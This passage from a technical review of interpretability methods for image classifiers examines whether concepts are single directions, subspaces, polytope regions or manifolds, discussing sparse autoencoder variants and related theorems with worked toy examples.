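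Two other proposals have been tested only on language models. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) forces the dot product of each unit's encoder vector and its atom to equal 1. The correct fur unit already satisfies this constraint, since (2/3, −1/3)·(2,1) = 1. With the constraint, SAEs from different random starts agreed more closely throughout training.

Gerasimov and colleagues instead pool the features of many runs, remove near-duplicates, and use the features most likely to reappear to start a new SAE. After brief further training, the new SAE reconstructs activations about as well as an ordinary one. This seems a sensible way to discard features that arise by chance, and a researcher could try it on an image classifier, though it would need several training runs. It can't remove an error that occurs in every run. If the sparsity penalty favours a "dog" unit that doesn't activate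 for huskies, that unit may reappear each time and pass the filter.

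## Is a concept a single straight direction?

Two runs can agree on a dictionary even if its units are the wrong shape for the concepts they represent. Most dictionary methods represent a concept as a single direction and treat a longer step along it as more of the concept. The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks store concepts this way. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) note in *From Flat to Hierarchical* that people use the name for several claims, including that a concept can be read from a weighted sum of neurons, that moving an activation along a direction changes the network's behaviour predictably, and that each activation is a sum of a few directions. Evidence for one of these claims does not necessarily support the others.

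### Why training a classifier favours straight directions

A classifier's last layer is linear, so it can separate classes only with flat boundaries, and the earlier layers have to arrange the activations so that flat boundaries work. This is a good reason to treat a concept as a straight direction, but only at the last layer and only for concepts that distinguish the classes there.

Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, prove that the factors behind the images can also become linear. They assume the following:

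- Each image comes from a vector z of d factors, scaled to length one. Different factors always give different images.
- All classes are equally common. Each class c has its own vector v_c, and the factors of its images scatter around v_c with a density proportional to exp(κ v_c·z), where κ sets how tightly they cluster.
- The differences between the class vectors span all d dimensions.
- The layer before the class scores has d neurons, and training reaches the lowest possible cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers.

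At the lowest loss, the predicted class probabilities equal the true ones. For any two classes, a and b, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities must therefore be the same whether we calculate it from the classifier or from the assumed densities:

(w_a − w_b)·f(x) = κ(v_a − v_b)·z,

where f(x) is the activation and w_a and w_b are the classifier's weights. The right-hand side is linear in z. Since this holds for every pair of classes, and their differences span the space, f(x) must be a linear function of z.

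The conclusion is linear because the logarithm of the density is linear in z. In simulations with five factors and 100 classes, a linear map from the activations recovered 99.8 per cent of the variance in the factors. With Gaussian scatter the figure was 99.6 per cent, probably because Gaussians of equal variance also give a linear log-ratio. It fell to 85.4 per cent with Laplace scatter, which doesn't give a linear log-ratio. Recovery was also worse with 20 factors (82.1 per cent) and when the images clustered very tightly around their class vectors (65.5 per cent).

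The theorem's assumptions are restrictive. Spanning d dimensions takes at least d + 1 classes, so with ImageNet's 1,000 classes the theorem can cover at most 999 factors. It also assumes as many neurons as factors, which excludes superposition. Reizinger and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't cover unequal class sizes, though this seems a mild restriction because unequal sizes would only add a constant to the log-ratio. They also acknowledge that the possible poses of an object form a space with a different shape from the one they assume. Even where every assumption holds, the theorem identifies the factors only up to a linear map, so we would know that fur and wheel lie along straight directions but not which directions.

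Reizinger and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to classify objects in several simple image datasets, then tried to predict other factors from its activations with a linear map. In one rendered dataset, the predictions had a correlation of 0.99 with object size, compared with 0.21 when the map used raw pixels. In photographs of real objects, the correlation with vertical position was 0.71. The researchers left out periodic factors such as orientation because they expected the network to represent them along curves, so these tests omit the concepts most likely to contradict the hypothesis.

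In a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, linear detectors also predicted most of the human-annotated yes-or-no factors significantly better than chance, although some, such as brightness, could be read even from an untrained network. All these results support the claim that many concepts can be read with weighted sums, but they do not show that the classifier uses those concepts or that each has a single direction of its own.

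### Concepts as subspaces

A single direction can fail to capture a concept such as orientation. Suppose a layer represents an object's angle θ by two numbers, cos θ and sin θ. The first number is 0.5 at both 60 and 300 degrees, and the value along any other single direction is also the same for some pair of angles. Recovering the angle requires both numbers, so the concept needs a plane, where its values lie on a circle.

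Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff (2023), in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, therefore define a concept as a subspace, which may have one dimension or many. They collect activations from the last convolutional layer and write each one as a combination of as few of the others as possible. Activations in the same plane can usually be built from one another, so these combinations reveal which ones belong together. After clustering the activations on this basis, they use PCA to find axes for each cluster. Whatever is perpendicular to all the concepts goes into an explicit remainder. (Chormai and colleagues also use subspaces, but perpendicular ones chosen for their relevance.)

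Because of the remainder, the parts of an activation always add up to the whole, and so do their contributions to a class score. Suppose the method finds only fur, (2,1), in the fur-and-wheel layer. The activation (7,5) then splits into

(7,5) = (7.6, 3.8) + (−0.6, 1.2).

The car score, −a₁ + 2a₂, is 0 for the fur part and 3 for the remainder, which adds up to the correct total. But the fur part is now 3.8 times (2,1), although the fur in the image contributes only 3 times (2,1). The wheel direction overlaps with the fur direction, and the method counts the overlap as fur because it has not found the wheel direction. Keeping the remainder preserves all the information, but the method can still attribute some of it to the wrong concept.

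Vielhaben and colleagues measure how much of a class's weight vector w the concepts cover:

η = 1 − ‖w⊥‖² / ‖w‖²,

where w⊥ is the part of w in the remainder. For the car score and the fur concept, η is 0. On ten ImageNet classes, with a ResNet-50 trained by an improved recipe, reaching an η of 0.5 took an average of 4.8 subspaces or 147 single PCA directions. Vielhaben and colleagues conclude that subspaces give much more concise explanations. This is true of the number of concepts, but the subspaces had 44 dimensions each on average, or about 210 in total, which is more than PCA needed. A person has only five things to name, but each name covers 44 dimensions of variation that the explanation doesn't describe. The comparison also left out NMF, which gives atoms that people recognise more reliably than PCA's.

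A test on images gives better evidence. Vielhaben and colleagues erased the regions belonging to each concept, starting with the most relevant, and filled the gaps with plausible content. Methods that required perpendicular concepts found only one relevant concept per class. In a photograph of a golden retriever, for example, they did not separate the head from the fur, while the subspaces without this requirement did. Among the methods that found several relevant concepts, accuracy fell fastest when the erased regions came from these subspaces.

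The number of dimensions needed also depends on how the network was trained. For the class "beach wagon", five subspaces gave an η of 0.89 in a ResNet-50 with its original weights, but 0.49 in the one trained with the improved recipe.

### Non-linear maps that can be undone

A subspace can contain a circle or a curve, but it doesn't straighten it. Take the activations (1,1), (4,2) and (9,3), which lie on the curve a₁ = a₂². With the new coordinates

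b₁ = a₁ − a₂² and b₂ = a₂,

all three have b₁ = 0, so b₂ alone describes them. The map is not linear, yet a₁ = b₁ + b₂² undoes it exactly.

*A Disentangling Invertible Interpretation Network for Explaining Latent Representations* (Esser, Rombach and Ommer, 2020) builds its map from many such steps, with small neural networks in place of the square. To define a concept, the user supplies pairs of images that share it, such as two animals of the same species. Training makes one group of coordinates similar between the two images in each pair and the other groups unrelated. A residual group holds everything the named concepts don't cover.

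Esser and colleagues applied the method to two classifiers. The first recognised coloured digits, and for a layer of 64 neurons the method assigned 22 coordinates to the digit, 11 to its colour and the rest to the residual. They then changed one group of coordinates at a time, mapped the result back to an activation and ran the rest of the classifier on it. Changing the digit group often changed the prediction, while changing the colour group had almost no effect. In the second classifier, a ResNet-50 trained on animal faces, the predictions were sensitive to the roundness of contours but not to greyscale. *Making Sense of CNNs* (2020) also uses invertible networks, to recover information missing from an existing classifier's activations.

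The map is invertible, so it leaves the classifier's accuracy unchanged. The same is true of many other invertible maps, so accuracy can't be used to choose among them. Locatello and colleagues' theorem shows how wide the choice is once non-linear maps are allowed. Esser and colleagues narrow the choice with image pairs, but only for concepts the user has thought of.

Straightening a concept can also complicate how the classifier uses it. If a class score is a₁, it becomes b₁ + b₂² in the new coordinates. The concept is simpler, but the rule for computing the score is more complicated, and the units' contributions may no longer add up to the score.

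### Regions instead of directions

ReLU causes another problem for directions, because an activation's effect can depend on its length. Suppose a neuron in the next layer computes ReLU(a₁ − 5). The activation (7, 5) gives 2, but (3.5, 2.5), which points in the same direction, gives 0.

*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) proposes using regions of the activation space as units. Each later ReLU neuron divides the space into a part where it is on and a part where it is off. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (2018) proves that all inputs with the same on-off pattern form a convex polytope, a flat-sided region without dents. Within one polytope, the network computes each output as a weighted sum plus a constant, so a direction has the same effect throughout it. Neighbouring polytopes differ in the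 state of only one neuron, and the network usually computes similar functions in them, so Black and colleagues treat a group of neighbours as one feature.

They tested three predictions on InceptionV1, with some parallel tests on the language model GPT-2:

- Small regions should have one meaning. When they clustered InceptionV1's activations, most clusters did, and some showed a specific kind of animal.
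- Boundaries should be denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class. They were, by a small but statistically significant margin that grew in later layers. An untrained network did not show this pattern.
- The predicted class should change where a lengthened or shortened activation crosses many boundaries. This was only partly true. Lengthening an activation could turn a cougar into a cheetah, but many such changes happened where boundaries were sparse.

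Black and colleagues also found that directions from NMF mostly had a single meaning in both models, which suggests that some directions keep their meaning across many polytopes. The number of polytopes grows exponentially with the number of neurons, and they say they are not sure the benefits of using polytopes outweigh the drawbacks. Polytopes add nothing at the last layer of a classifier, because no ReLU follows it and the whole space is one region, so the polytope account is mainly useful for earlier layers.

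### The shape that each sparse autoencoder assumes

An SAE's encoder also builds in assumptions about the shape of concepts. A ReLU unit is active when a weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold, so it responds to everything on one side of a flat boundary. Suppose three breeds of dog lie at 1, 2 and 3 along the same line. One unit can isolate the first breed and another the third, but any unit that responds to the second must also respond to at least one of the others.

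Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) show in *Projecting Assumptions* that JumpReLU has the same limitation. TopK can separate concepts that lie at different angles, but it assumes that they all have the same number of dimensions. On five synthetic clusters with between 6 and 126 dimensions, TopK explained 80 per cent of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded the cluster's number of dimensions.

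Their alternative, SpaDE, measures the squared distance from an activation to each of a set of learned points. It reverses the sign of these distances, subtracts a common threshold chosen so that the final codes add up to 1, and sets negative results to zero. Squared distances of 1, 1.4 and 3 give codes of 0.7, 0.3 and 0. A unit can now respond to the middle breed alone, because its point only has to be close to that breed's activations. On artificial clusters, the best SpaDE units scored an F₁ of 1 for a concept that no flat boundary could isolate, while ReLU and JumpReLU units scored at most 0.5.

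Hindupur and colleagues also compared the designs on the encoder DINOv2, using images from ten ImageNet classes. SpaDE's best units matched the classes most closely, with an F₁ score of 1 for four of them. This test suits SpaDE because each image belongs to one class and a code based on distances resembles soft clustering. Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only mutually exclusive concepts and that SpaDE's units can become too specialised. Concepts such as fur and wheel can appear together, and an image with both may be far from the learned points for either.

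Costa and colleagues also consider hierarchy among concepts. They cite evidence from language models that a broad concept and its subtypes have perpendicular directions, while subtypes at the same level may overlap. Their matching-pursuit SAE (MP-SAE) finds the atom that best fits the activation, subtracts its contribution, and repeats this on the remainder. If "dog" and "husky" are perpendicular, subtracting one doesn't change the other, so the method can find both. It does worse when overlapping atoms are active together. For the activation (7,5), it assigns 3.8 to the fur atom and then 0.36 to the wheel atom, but the correct amounts are 3 and 1.

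In a test on an artificial tree of 20 concepts, ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs merged subtypes with their parents, while a Matryoshka SAE kept the levels separate but distorted the relations between subtypes. MP-SAE recovered both the levels and the relations between subtypes until the overlap between subtypes became large.

On real activations from CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and a vision transformer, the SAE that searches for atoms one at a time explained more variance than other SAEs with the same number of active atoms. This is weaker evidence for hierarchy, because that search may find better codes whether or not the concepts are hierarchical. Chiaburu and colleagues also found that better reconstruction does not necessarily make the units clearer.

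### Mixtures and landmarks

*Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) derives another shape from how transformers work. It studies DINO, a vision encoder trained without class labels. Each attention head in a transformer outputs a weighted average of several vectors, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. With three vectors, the output must lie within the triangle they form. The network then adds the outputs of its heads, so one head might contribute a mixture of animals, another a mixture of colours and a third a mixture of textures. A fluffy brown rabbit would be close to one corner of each shape.

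On this account, a concept is a region around a landmark. An activation can move towards "rabbit" only by moving away from the other animals, and it can't continue past the corner, whereas a direction has no end. *Into the Rabbit Hull* presents this as a hypothesis that its measurements suggest. It also reports that information about position in the image compresses into two dimensions, and such information is hard to describe with a single direction. The argument from attention does not apply to convolutional classifiers, which have no attention heads. Even in a transformer, other layers transform the activations without averaging them.

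A dictionary of straight atoms can still represent a curved concept, but we should read the atoms differently. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) distinguishes two ways to capture a manifold, meaning a curve or a smooth surface. The distinction is geometric, not a finding about a particular classifier. In the first, a fixed group of atoms spans the space that contains the manifold. For the circle of orientations, four atoms pointing right, left, up and down are enough, and most angles activate two of them. In the second, the atoms are landmarks on the manifold itself. Twelve landmarks, one every 30 degrees, would cover the circle well, since a mixture of two neighbours falls at most 3.4 per cent short of it.

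In both cases, someone who looks at one atom sees one orientation and learns nothing about the circle. Gorton's curve-detecting units in InceptionV1 look like landmarks of this kind. If they are, the right unit of explanation is the whole family of curve detectors, and it is a mistake to ask whether each one is a separate concept.

### Flexible maps can find structure the classifier ignores

Each step from neurons to directions, subspaces and non-linear maps lets a method fit more concepts, but also makes it easier to find something the classifier doesn't use. For example, take the concept "either fur or a wheel, but not both". In the fur-and-wheel layer, images with one of the two lie at (2,1) and (1,2), while images with neither or both lie at (0,0) and (3,3). No flat boundary separates these pairs, but a flexible map could give the concept its own coordinate. That coordinate would predict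 the concept perfectly even if no later layer computed it.

Subspaces have a milder version of this problem. At the last layer, a subspace contributes to a class score through a single weighted sum, so only one direction in a 44-dimensional subspace affects the score for any one class. The other 43 dimensions may matter for other classes, but someone who looks at typical images for the subspace cannot tell which of the images' shared properties led to this prediction.

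How much flexibility is justified therefore depends on what follows the layer. Vielhaben and colleagues argue that linear subspaces are the most general structure worth using before a linear last layer, because the classifier cannot separate anything more complicated there. Earlier in the network, the layers that follow are non-linear and could use a curved concept, which a linear method might miss.

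One can test whether a classifier uses a proposed unit by changing the unit, mapping the change back to an activation and running the original classifier. In Esser and colleagues' digit classifier, colour had 11 coordinates of its own and a clear meaning, but the predictions hardly depended on it.
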